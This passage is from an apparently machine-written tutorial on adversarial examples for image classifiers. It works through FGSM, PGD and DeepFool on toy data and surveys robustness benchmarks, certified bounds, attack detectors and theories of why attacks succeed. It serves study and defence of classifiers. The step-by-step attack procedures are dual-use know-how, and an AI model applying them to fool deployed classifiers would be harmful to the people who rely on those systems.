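The rule f(x) = x1x2 − 1.5 shows this on the ten samples. It makes the same ten predictions as 3x1 + 4x2 − 10, including the mistakes on E and J, but its boundary is a hyperbola with two branches. Its gradient is (x2, x1), so the effect of changing one feature depends on the value of the other. For the eight correct samples, the distances in the ℓ∞ norm are:

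| Sample | Features | Score | Estimated distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| C | (3, 1) | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| H | (0, 2) | −1.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| I | (2, 0) | −1.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| G | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| B | (2, 2) | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| F | (0, 0) | −1.5 | none | 1.22 |
| A | (4, 2) | 6.5 | 1.08 | 1.42 |

The estimate is too low for the positive samples, because the slope flattens toward the boundary, and too high for the negative samples, because it steepens. F has no estimate because its gradient is zero. By these estimates, an attack with ε = 0.6 could move only C and D across the boundary, but it could also move H and I.

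### Repeating small steps

FGSM with ε = 0.6 fails on H. The gradient of the score at (0, 2) is (2, 0), so FGSM raises only the first feature and moves H to (0.6, 2), where the score is −0.3. Once the first feature is above zero, raising the second would also increase the score, but FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the starting point.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes a new gradient after every step. Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. For the ℓ∞ norm, with a step size α smaller than ε, it works as follows:

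1. Start at the sample x, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and change each feature by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. If a feature is now more than ε from its original value, return it to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat stages 2 and 3 until the prediction changes or the steps run out.

The ℓ2 version takes steps of length α along the gradient and shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it gets longer. With ε = 0.6 and α = 0.3, the ℓ∞ version flips H in three steps:

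| Step | Gradient of the score | Before projection | After projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0.3, 2) | (0.3, 2) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (2, 0.3) | (0.6, 2.3) | (0.6, 2.3) | −0.12 |
| 3 | (2.3, 0.6) | (0.9, 2.6) | (0.6, 2.6) | 0.06 |

Sample I flips in the same way, with the two features swapped. FGSM flips only C and D, so it gives a robust error of 40 per cent, while PGD gives the true figure of 60 per cent.

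A single long step can also overshoot. With ε = 3, FGSM moves D from (1, 2) to (−2, −1), where the product of the features is again 2 and the score is again 0.5. D has crossed the whole negative region and landed beyond the other branch of the hyperbola. An attack that takes small steps and stops when the prediction first changes flips D almost at once.

### Stepping to the linearised boundary

PGD takes ε as given and raises the loss as far as it can. DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, instead searches for a short perturbation by repeating the projection that is exact for a linear classifier:

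1. At the current point, compute the original class's lead over each rival, and the gradient of each lead.
2. Divide each lead by the length of its gradient, which estimates the distance to that rival's boundary, and choose the nearest rival.
3. Move to that linearised boundary by subtracting the gradient times the lead divided by the gradient's squared length.
4. Repeat until the prediction changes, then lengthen the total perturbation by 2 per cent.

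Sample C starts at (3, 1) with a score of 1.5 and a gradient of (1, 3). The first step takes it to (2.85, 0.55), where the score is 0.07. The second takes it to about (2.846, 0.527), where the score is 0.0001. Before the final lengthening, the perturbation is 0.497 long. The nearest point on the boundary is 0.493 from the starting point, so DeepFool comes within 1 per cent of the shortest perturbation.

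DeepFool does less well on H. The first step lands on the boundary at (0.75, 2), where the score is zero, so no later step can correct the direction. The nearest boundary point is near (0.68, 2.21), at a distance of 0.71. DeepFool always finds a perturbation that works, but a shorter one may exist.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful perturbation proves that a sample is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, because another attack might succeed. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adversarial training, uses different symbols for the perturbation that an attack returns and the one that maximises the loss, and defines robust loss by the second. Experiments can measure only the first. A network's measured robust error is therefore a lower bound on its true robust error, and all of the uncertainty is in the adversarial error, because counting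 non-adversarial errors requires no attack.

Estimates of the same network's adversarial error can differ widely between attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives results for a defended CIFAR-10 network with a non-adversarial error of 13.6 per cent. At ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, its measured adversarial error is 25.9 per cent with FGSM, 33.7 per cent with 20-step PGD, 35.3 per cent with 100-step PGD, and 38.3 per cent with the strongest evaluation.

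Researchers now usually report results under AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as an ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. A sample counts as robust only if all four fail. The TRADES network from the earlier comparison of defences had an adversarial error of 28.3 per cent under an attack of 20 gradient steps. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack, a TRADES network with the same non-adversarial error and almost the same ε has an adversarial error of 31.8 per cent.

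The documentation for the *RobustBench* leaderboard's software, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, shows the same effect on 50 CIFAR-10 images. Before any attack, the network classifies 46 of them correctly. A simple PGD attack leaves 29 correct, a stronger gradient attack leaves 27, and another with a different loss leaves 26. Fifty images are enough to compare attacks but far too few to rate a network. This network's accuracy under attack is 52 per cent on these images and 59.5 per cent in the leaderboard's evaluation.

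Testing on fewer images to save computation can also overstate a network's accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) evaluates networks on a quarter of the test images and reports accuracies about 0.5 per cent above the leaderboard's.

### Misleading gradients

An attack may fail because the network is robust, or because the gradient is a poor guide. Sample F shows the second case. Its gradient under the curved rule is exactly (0, 0) because the score is flat there, so FGSM doesn't move F at any strength, and DeepFool divides by zero. Yet F lies only 1.22 from the boundary in the ℓ∞ norm. If PGD starts from a random point near F and takes small steps, it almost always finds a nonzero gradient to follow, and with ε = 1.25 it reaches (1.25, 1.25) or (−1.25, −1.25), where the prediction changes.

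Training can produce misleading gradients too. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network with equal weight on the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples, which reduced the error under FGSM from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Such networks misclassified about 1 per cent of unaltered digits, so almost all of the errors under FGSM were adversarial.

Judging by another result in the same paper, 17.9 per cent was too low. When Goodfellow and colleagues computed the perturbations on the original network and applied them to the adversarially trained one, it misclassified 19.6 per cent of the examples. An attacker using a network's own gradient should do at least as well as one using another network's gradient. FGSM must therefore have missed some errors within the allowed perturbation size, and the robust error was at least 19.6 per cent.

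Later work found much more drastic failures. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tests FreeAT, a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, accuracy is 40.2 per cent at ε = 8/255 and 28.0 per cent at 12/255, but zero at 16/255. On the harder CIFAR-100, a method that trains on single noisy gradient steps has 10.3 per cent accuracy at 16/255 and zero at 32/255, while training on ten-step PGD gives 4.1 per cent at 32/255. Researchers call such a collapse catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but remains vulnerable to stronger ones.

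Several checks can expose a misleading gradient:

- **More steps and more random starts.** If the error keeps rising, the first attack was too weak.
- **A larger ε.** The error must not fall as ε grows, as it did for one of the ballot networks.
- **Perturbations from another network.** These cut the accuracy of one defence on RobustBench, a network built on differential equations, from 71.3 to 64.2 per cent.
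- **Attacks without gradients.** Thirty restarts of Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs, together with one more gradient attack, cut another defence from 18.5 to 7.4 per cent.
- **A substitute gradient.** If one operation in the network has no useful gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth stand-in when computing the direction. This lowered a third defence from 75.3 to 73.1 per cent.

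Croce and colleagues also restrict which defences they accept. A network must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, must give the same output each time, and must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Some weak defences still meet the rules, including four from 2019 and 2020 that are on the leaderboard with less than 2 per cent accuracy under attack.

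### A distance within which no flip exists

A guarantee has to cover every perturbation, including those that no attack has tried. One way to get it is to limit how fast the scores can change. A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r moves its list of scores by at most L·r. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, an October paper on catching attacked inputs, state the standard result. If the predicted class leads the runner-up by q, no perturbation shorter than

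q / (c·L), where c = 2^((p − 1)/p)

in the p norm can change the prediction. In the ℓ2 norm, c is √2, because the lead shrinks fastest when the leading score falls and its rival rises by the same amount. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, no perturbation shorter than 0.35 works. For a two-class linear classifier with a single score, c drops out and L is ‖w‖2, so the guaranteed distance equals the exact margin.

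On a curved score, the guarantee falls short of the true distance. The gradient of x1x2 − 1.5 grows without limit, so no single L covers all inputs. But within a distance r of C, the gradient is never longer than 3.162 + r, and the score can change by at most r·(3.162 + r). This stays below C's score of 1.5 up to r = 0.418. The same calculation for H gives 0.581. Together with DeepFool, this encloses the true ℓ2 distance from both sides:

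| Sample | No flip within | True distance | Flip found by DeepFool at |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.418 | 0.493 | 0.497 |
| H | 0.581 | 0.711 | 0.750 |

The simplest upper bound on a network's L is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. This bound can be extremely loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can double a distance, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they change nothing, so the true L is 1. Ten such pairs give a bound about a million times too large, and the guaranteed distance shrinks by the same factor.

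Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call the numerical bounds for ordinary trained networks vacuous. Builders can instead design a network to have L = 1, but this lowers its accuracy on unperturbed data. Randomised smoothing avoids the need for L by taking a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, but it requires hundreds or thousands of runs of the network per prediction.

A proof and a strong attack can together determine the adversarial error almost exactly. For example, RobustBench lists a small five-layer network that classifies 44.73 per cent of the unperturbed images correctly and 32.64 per cent under attack. For 32.24 per cent, the network is proven to be correct under any allowed perturbation. Its adversarial error is therefore between 12.09 and 12.49 per cent, but its non-adversarial error is more than 55 per cent.

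### The two kinds of error on CIFAR-10

In April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues topped the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. It classified 93.68 per cent of the images correctly without an attack and 73.71 per cent under attack. The table splits these and other results on the list into non-adversarial and adversarial errors, in per cent.

| Network | Non-adversarial error | Adversarial error | Robust error |
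|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.22 | 94.78 | 100 |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 12.86 | 43.10 | 55.96 |
| TRADES, 2019 | 15.08 | 31.84 | 46.92 |
| Proven robustness, 2020 | 55.27 | 12.09 | 67.36 |
| Cui and colleagues, 2024 | 7.84 | 24.43 | 32.27 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 6.32 | 19.97 | 26.29 |

Between 2018 and 2024, the best entries roughly halved both kinds of error. Any given training method may still reduce one kind while increasing the other, as TRADES does when its multiplier changes, but larger networks and more training images can reduce both. Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic images to the training data, but their network still makes about three adversarial errors for every non-adversarial one.

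It is hard to tell from such a list how much robust training reduces ordinary accuracy, because the networks differ in size and design. *VanillaBench* warns that comparing robust networks with averages over mixed designs doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The network of Cui and colleagues allows a better comparison because it has the same architecture as the one with ordinary training. In this pair, robust training raises non-adversarial error by 2.6 percentage points and lowers adversarial error by 70 points. But Cui and colleagues also used 20 million synthetic images, and without these the increase in non-adversarial error might have been larger.

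All the adversarial errors in the table are lower bounds, although AutoAttack is a demanding test for the top entries. *VanillaBench* counts 98 robust networks on the list, none published after 2024, so the list may not include the most robust network of 2026.

### Small score gaps as a warning sign

Running a strong attack on every input takes a lot of computation, whereas every prediction already includes the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a network margin-consistent if a larger lead always goes with a larger distance to the boundary. In such a network, the lead ranks samples by how easy they are to flip. Every two-class linear classifier has this property, but one with more classes may not, because the distance is the lead divided by a number that depends on the pair of classes.

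The paper measures consistency with Kendall's τ, the share of sample pairs that both quantities put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1. For the eight correct samples under the curved rule, the size of the score and the true ℓ∞ distance give the same order for 18 of the 28 pairs and opposite orders for four. The other six pairs have equal scores and count as zero, so τ is 0.5. F and C, for example, both have a score of size 1.5, but F is almost three times as far from the boundary. Dividing the score by the gradient raises τ only to 0.61, with F's missing estimate treated as infinite.

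A high τ would let a program flag fragile predictions without running an attack. But τ measures only order, so a network can have a τ of 1 while every sample is easy to flip. Measuring τ also requires distances to the decision boundary, and for a network these usually come from an attack, which may overestimate them.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues use the lead for a different purpose, to recognise inputs that someone has already attacked. Their argument follows from the Lipschitz limit. Suppose an ℓ2 attack of size at most ε moves a sample from class a to class b. Class a led b by at least q(x) before the attack, and b leads a by at least q(x̂) afterwards, where x̂ is the attacked input. The gap between the two scores has changed by at least q(x) + q(x̂), and it can't change by more than √2·L·ε, so

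q(x̂) ≤ √2·L·ε − q(x)

A successful attack therefore leaves the sample with a small lead. The defender doesn't know q(x), but q(x) is never negative, so refusing every input with a lead of at most √2·L·ε catches every successful attack within the limit, however the attacker found it.

The linear rule 3x1 + 4x2 − 10 shows the detector's drawback. With ε = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, an attack can change the score by at most 2.5, so the detector rejects every input with a score between −2.5 and 2.5. It rejects D and H after the attack, when their scores are −1.5 and 0.5, but it also rejects D, H and J without an attack. In general, the detector rejects every sample that a linear classifier gets right but an attacker could flip, even without an attack. It accepts E, which is misclassified with a score of −3, because it guards only against adversarial errors.

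Zhang, Zhu and colleagues caught every successful attack on a CIFAR-10 network built to have L = 1, as the proof requires. The detector refused 10.5 per cent of unaltered images at ε = 0.1, 31.5 per cent at 0.3 and 58.5 per cent at 0.5. Refusing every image whose certified distance on the same network was below ε would have excluded 22, 59 and 86 per cent respectively.

For ordinary networks they replace L with a local estimate. The defender perturbs the incoming image with a PGD attack of its own and measures how fast the lead changes. One version also moves the image to a nearby point with a larger lead and measures from there. This second version gave the following results, in per cent:

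| Network and images | ε (ℓ2) | Attacks caught | Unaltered images refused | Attacks caught with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100 | 29.9 | 75.0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100 | 93.6 | 78.8 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.1 | 100 | 3.6 | 63.0 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.3 | 26.6 | 77.5 |

The proof covers an attacked image only if the local estimate is large enough, and checking this requires the original image. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had the originals in their experiments, but a defender in practice would not, and so could not tell which refusals the proof covers. An attacker who knows about the detector can aim for the largest possible lead in the wrong class. When the researchers tested this strategy, no attacks got past the detector on CIFAR-10, and at most 0.9 per cent did on ImageNet. A better attack might succeed more often.

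The larger problem is that the detector rejects unaltered images. At ε = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, the attack strength RobustBench uses to test CIFAR-10 networks, the detector rejects 93.6 per cent of them on the ordinary VGG16. Adversarial training of the same network cut this share to 32.2 per cent because it moved the unaltered images farther from the boundary. The detector still caught at least 99 per cent of attacks.

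## Where the two kinds of error lie relative to the true boundary

Every adversarial error lies within ε of the decision boundary, but it may be far from the true boundary, which separates inputs by the class they really belong to. In the two-point tilt example, an attack needs to move a positive sample by only 0.1 to get it across the tilted boundary. If the true boundary is the vertical line x1 = 0, the moved sample is still 0.99 from it, so the classifier misclassifies an input that clearly belongs to the positive class.

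If the decision boundary matched the true boundary, the classifier would make no non-adversarial errors. An attack could then flip only samples within ε of the true boundary, which are borderline cases that a person might also get wrong after a small change.

To measure how far a network's errors lie from the true boundary, researchers use artificial data for which they can compute that boundary. Nobody knows where the boundary is for photographs.

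### Curves that do or do not cross themselves

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network to tell whether a curve crosses itself. A program generates each curve from 1,200 random numbers. It computes 100 points along the curve, checks whether the line through them crosses itself, and turns them into an image of 60 × 60 pixels. Small changes to the numbers give a slightly different curve that is just as realistic, and the program can recompute its correct label.

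The network, a ResNet-34, was trained on 66 million images, each used only once, and classified 98.75 per cent of new images correctly. With about 33,000 images, the same training reached only 89.35 per cent.

To measure a sample's distance from the true boundary, Kindermans and Staats changed the sample's 1,200 numbers until the curve gained or lost a crossing. They used a second network, trained on curves drawn in a different way, to choose the direction of the change, which made the first network's mistakes less likely to affect the measurement. They tried nine ℓ2 limits on the size of the change, from 0.01875 to 4.8, and recorded the smallest one at which the correct label changed. This may overestimate the distance, because the search can miss a shorter route.

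Of the non-adversarial errors, 53 per cent lay within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 6 per cent of all samples. A change of that size barely alters the drawing, so about half of these errors were on borderline curves. In many of the misclassified images, the crossing is hard to see.

An ℓ2 attack on the pixels with ε = 0.15 cut accuracy to 12.86 per cent, so about 86 per cent of the samples were adversarial errors. Spread over 3,600 pixels, this perturbation is a typical change of 0.0025 per pixel, less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Unlike the non-adversarial errors, the adversarial errors occurred at any distance from the true boundary, in nearly the same proportions as in the whole test set. Some of this similarity is unavoidable when an attack flips most of the test set. But samples within 0.01875 of the true boundary can make up at most about 7 per cent of the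 adversarial errors, even if the attack flipped every one of them.

Kindermans and Staats then ran projected gradient descent on the 1,200 numbers instead of the pixels, so that every attacked image was a curve the program could have drawn. They compared the network's prediction with the new curve's label, as in the error-region definition. An attack strength of 0.075 did the most damage of the nine tested, lowering accuracy to 94.8 per cent. Stronger attacks did less damage because they changed the correct label more often and could turn a difficult curve into an easy one. These adversarial errors were closer to the true boundary than typical samples, but not as close as the non-adversarial errors.

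The strengths of the two attacks aren't comparable, since one limits how much the pixels change and the other limits how much the numbers behind the drawing change. Still, the attack on those numbers did far less damage at any strength than the pixel attack. Kindermans and Staats conclude that nearly all the successful pixel attacks produce images outside the data manifold, the set of images that the drawing program can produce.

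### Training with noise on the curves

If attacks succeed by leaving the set of realistic images, enlarging that set should make the network more resistant to them. Kindermans and Staats retrained the network with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to the pixels. The noise vector has a length of about 4.8, which is 32 times the length of the attack, so the attacked images now lie well within the range of the training images. Accuracy under the same attack rose from 12.86 to 92.84 per cent. The remaining adversarial errors were about as close to the true boundary as the non-adversarial errors, and the crossings in them were harder to see.

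Two details complicate this explanation. Random noise of the same length as the attack did much less harm to the retrained network, although training had made both kinds of change equally likely. Kindermans and Staats also split the attacks on this network into a part that the drawing program could have produced and a part that it couldn't. Most of the attacks' effect came from the part that the program couldn't have produced, even though the attacks looked meaningful because they concentrated on a relevant region of the drawing.

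Noise training also helped far more here than it did for Ford and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One reason may be the number of pixels, since the noise-trained network's accuracy on curves of 120 × 120 pixels was 88.52 per cent at the same change per pixel, down from 92.84. Photographs are also harder to label than curves, and the curve network had about 55 times as many training images as ImageNet contains. Kindermans and Staats expect that networks trained on a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet would still be open to attack.

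### Errors near almost every point of a sphere

An attack can succeed without moving a sample off the data distribution. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used two classes spread evenly over two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. Any surface between the spheres separates the classes perfectly. If the true boundary is halfway between them, every sample is 0.15 from it, so no sample is borderline.

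A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points with 500 features each, made no errors on 20 million new points. Gilmer and colleagues then attacked it by moving each sample along its own sphere, which can't change the correct label or the distance to the true boundary. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

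A simpler network shows how it can be wrong so close to almost every sample and yet almost never wrong on a random one. After a rotation of the features, its score is

f(z) = α1z1² + α2z2² + … + α500z500² − 1

and a positive score means the outer sphere. The network is right everywhere if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. On the inner sphere the squared features add up to 1, and for a random point each is about 1/500. The score is then close to the average of the αs minus 1, so values that are too high and too low cancel out.

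Suppose half of the αs are 1.1 and the other half are 0.5. The average is 0.8, so a typical inner point gets a score of −0.2, which is correct. An attacker can move the point to increase the share of its squared length that comes from the features with α = 1.1. Once that share exceeds five sixths, the score becomes positive and the point is misclassified. A move of only 0.36 is enough to reach this threshold. When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million samples, many of its αs were outside the correct range, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect rule and no adversarial examples remained.

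They also prove a limit for every classifier, whatever its design. Suppose that a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere:

1. The arrangement of errors that keeps the average point farthest from an error is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut.
2. With many features n, nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator. A random point's height above it is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√n.
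3. A cap that covers a share μ of the surface therefore begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function used earlier for noise.
4. A typical point is near the equator, so this height is also roughly its distance from the nearest error.

For 500 features, the formula gives these limits:

| Share of the inner sphere misclassified | Largest possible average distance to an error |
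|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |

When errors become 100,000 times rarer, the distance only slightly more than doubles. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the limit. On this dataset, a classifier can become much more robust only by making far fewer non-adversarial errors.

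This result doesn't carry over directly to images, because the proof relies on the samples spreading equally in all directions, while MNIST images vary mostly along a few. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1 per cent of MNIST images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. A convolutional network they trained had a lower error rate, 0.7 per cent, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. The number of non-adversarial errors therefore can't explain why this network's adversarial errors are so close. Another region, cut off along a direction in which the images hardly vary, contains 0.01 per cent of them but lies 0.084 away on average. A boundary there would lie close to the images while misclassifying few of them, as the tilted boundaries of Tanay and Griffin do.

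The effect also depends on the number of features. With fewer than 100, the attack found no errors on the spheres. Kindermans and Staats add that points on a high-dimensional sphere aren't pictures, so it makes little sense to ask whether a change to one is visible. They also note that the two classes don't overlap, unlike 1s and 7s in MNIST, some of which look the same.

### A separate limit on the direction that matters

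A limit on perturbation length treats all directions alike, including those that change the true class. Shi and Ding show this with a handwritten 1 from MNIST. One perturbation of length 2.34 made a network misclassify the digit. They drew another of almost the same length by hand, which in their view changed the digit so much that a person would no longer call it a 1. A classifier that resisted every perturbation of this length would have to classify both images as a 1.

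They therefore propose a stricter definition for two normally distributed classes that differ only in their means. The line through the two means gives the signal direction, the only direction that carries information about the class. A strong adversarial example must lie within ε of the original sample and differ from it by at most δ along the signal direction. In the two-point tilt example, the signal direction is x1. The attack on the tilted boundary moves the sample only 0.01 along x1, so it counts as a strong adversarial example even if δ is 0.02. With the vertical boundary, an attacker has to move the sample by 1 along x1, so if δ is 0.5 no attack succeeds, however large ε is.

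If θ is the tilt of the boundary, the worst perturbation moves the sample by β = min(ε·cos θ, δ) along the signal direction and uses the rest of its length sideways. This reduces the margin by

g = β·cos θ + √(ε² − β²)·sin θ

The robust error follows from the earlier formula for normally distributed classes, with g in place of ε. Shi and Ding illustrate the definition with images of 361 features, in which only the central one differs between the classes. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, each mean is 4 from the midpoint, ε is 5.7 and δ is 1.2. For a boundary through the midpoint, the formula gives these robust errors:

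| Tilt | Limit on length only (%) | Both limits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 95.5 | 0.3 |
| 10° | 96.1 | 3.7 |
| 20° | 97.4 | 23 |
| 30° | 98.7 | 64 |

The non-adversarial error is below 0.03 per cent in every row. When only length is limited, even the Bayes classifier fails, because the attack can move most samples into the other class. When both limits apply, the robust error depends mainly on the tilt, which better training can reduce.

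To reduce the robust error, Shi and Ding trained a support vector machine, kept its ten largest weights and set the rest to zero. This brought the robust error under both limits close to the Bayes classifier's. The method worked only because few features mattered, and it failed when they spread the same difference between the classes evenly over all 361 features.

Under the second limit, a sample less than 1.2 from the midpoint can still cross it and change class, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.3 per cent at zero tilt. The error-region definition handles such cases exactly, but it requires the true label of every perturbed input. Shi and Ding's definition requires only a direction, but nobody knows that direction for photographs either. They suggest using the direction in which the relative likelihood of the two classes changes fastest at each input, but computing it requires knowing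 the data distribution.

### Features that predict the class but are easy to change

Shi and Ding assume that movement across the signal direction carries no information about the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that for real images it often does. They call any number computed from the input a feature. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation with a small perturbation.

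The second feature in the earlier example with unequal variances is of this kind. The Bayes classifier relies heavily on it, which gives it a tilt of 78°. A large tilt can therefore be the most accurate choice rather than a fault of training.

To test whether real attacks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took each CIFAR-10 training image and chose a target class at random.
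2. They perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to the target class.
3. They gave the perturbed image the target class as its new label, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after ordinary training and 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what people see in the pictures would misclassify the test images. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

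On this view, the samples are far from the true boundary only if human judgment defines that boundary. Training for accuracy doesn't favor a dog's ears over a faint pattern that predicts "dog" equally well. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people may miss these patterns because human eyesight isn't sharp enough or because the patterns are spread across the whole image.

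The experiment shows that attacks can exploit predictive features, but not that all attacks do. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples from which a new network could learn almost nothing. They also note that in the version with random labels, a small part of the accuracy can come from robust features that the perturbations changed slightly.

The curve study gives another reason for doubt. Its labels depend only on whether a curve crosses itself, and Kindermans and Staats are confident that their data contain no misleading correlations. A tiny perturbation still changed how the network classified most of the images. Kindermans and Staats don't claim to refute Ilyas and colleagues, and curves with crossings might still differ from the others in ways a network can use.

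Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful the non-robust features are. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they made one set of CIFAR-10 images with only robust features and one with only non-robust features. They trained networks on each set by ordinary training with labels and by three methods that use no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on the original images. In the worst of the four cases, this ratio was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones.

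Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for only one kind of training. The original claim does not require them to work for other kinds. A pattern can predict the label in new photographs, as the 63.3 per cent figure shows, and still be of little use for filling in missing parts of an image.

### Two tests from 2026

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how many attacks use predictive features. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. A perturbation that adds features of another class should also change the copies' outputs, while one that exploits a quirk of the attacked network should barely change them. Each attack's score is the change in the copies' average output, divided by the typical difference between their outputs for unaltered images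 of the two classes. The table counts successful attacks with a score below 0.10 as bugs, the paper's term for attacks that don't rely on predictive features. All figures are for CIFAR-10 and the ℓ∞ norm.

| Training | ε | Accuracy under attack (%) | Bugs among successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7 | 39.6 |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
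| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

Both accounts are therefore partly right, and how much each explains depends on the attack strength. The bugs still exist at 8/255, because a larger limit allows every smaller perturbation too. The attack keeps raising the probability of its chosen class after the prediction has changed, and under a larger limit it ends up adding features of that class.

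The two kinds of attack also differed in other tests. Crawford and colleagues repeated the mislabelled-image experiment and got 62.0 per cent accuracy with random target classes. With perturbations designed not to affect the copies, accuracy was 11.3 per cent, close to guessing. Cropping, flipping or slightly rotating the images with these perturbations and changing their colours restored the correct classification for 86 per cent of them. Ordinary attacks still worked after the same changes 95 per cent of the time.

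Crawford and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that perturbs the weights instead of the inputs. At 1/255 it reduced the share of bugs from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent and raised accuracy under attack to 79.1 per cent. But the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to change the predictive features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. A defence can evidently remove quirks of a single network without making its features harder to change.

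Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation instead. They studied the region of inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90 per cent confidence. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passed that threshold. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the sampled images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real images of one class vary mainly in about 10. Most of the samples still looked like noise. If each class's region extends in nearly every direction, any image will be close to the region of some other class.

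Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust. This is only a correlation, and the sampling method may produce part of it. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to random noise, the sampled image is still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. The region's closeness to the starting noise may then cause its high dimension, rather than the reverse.
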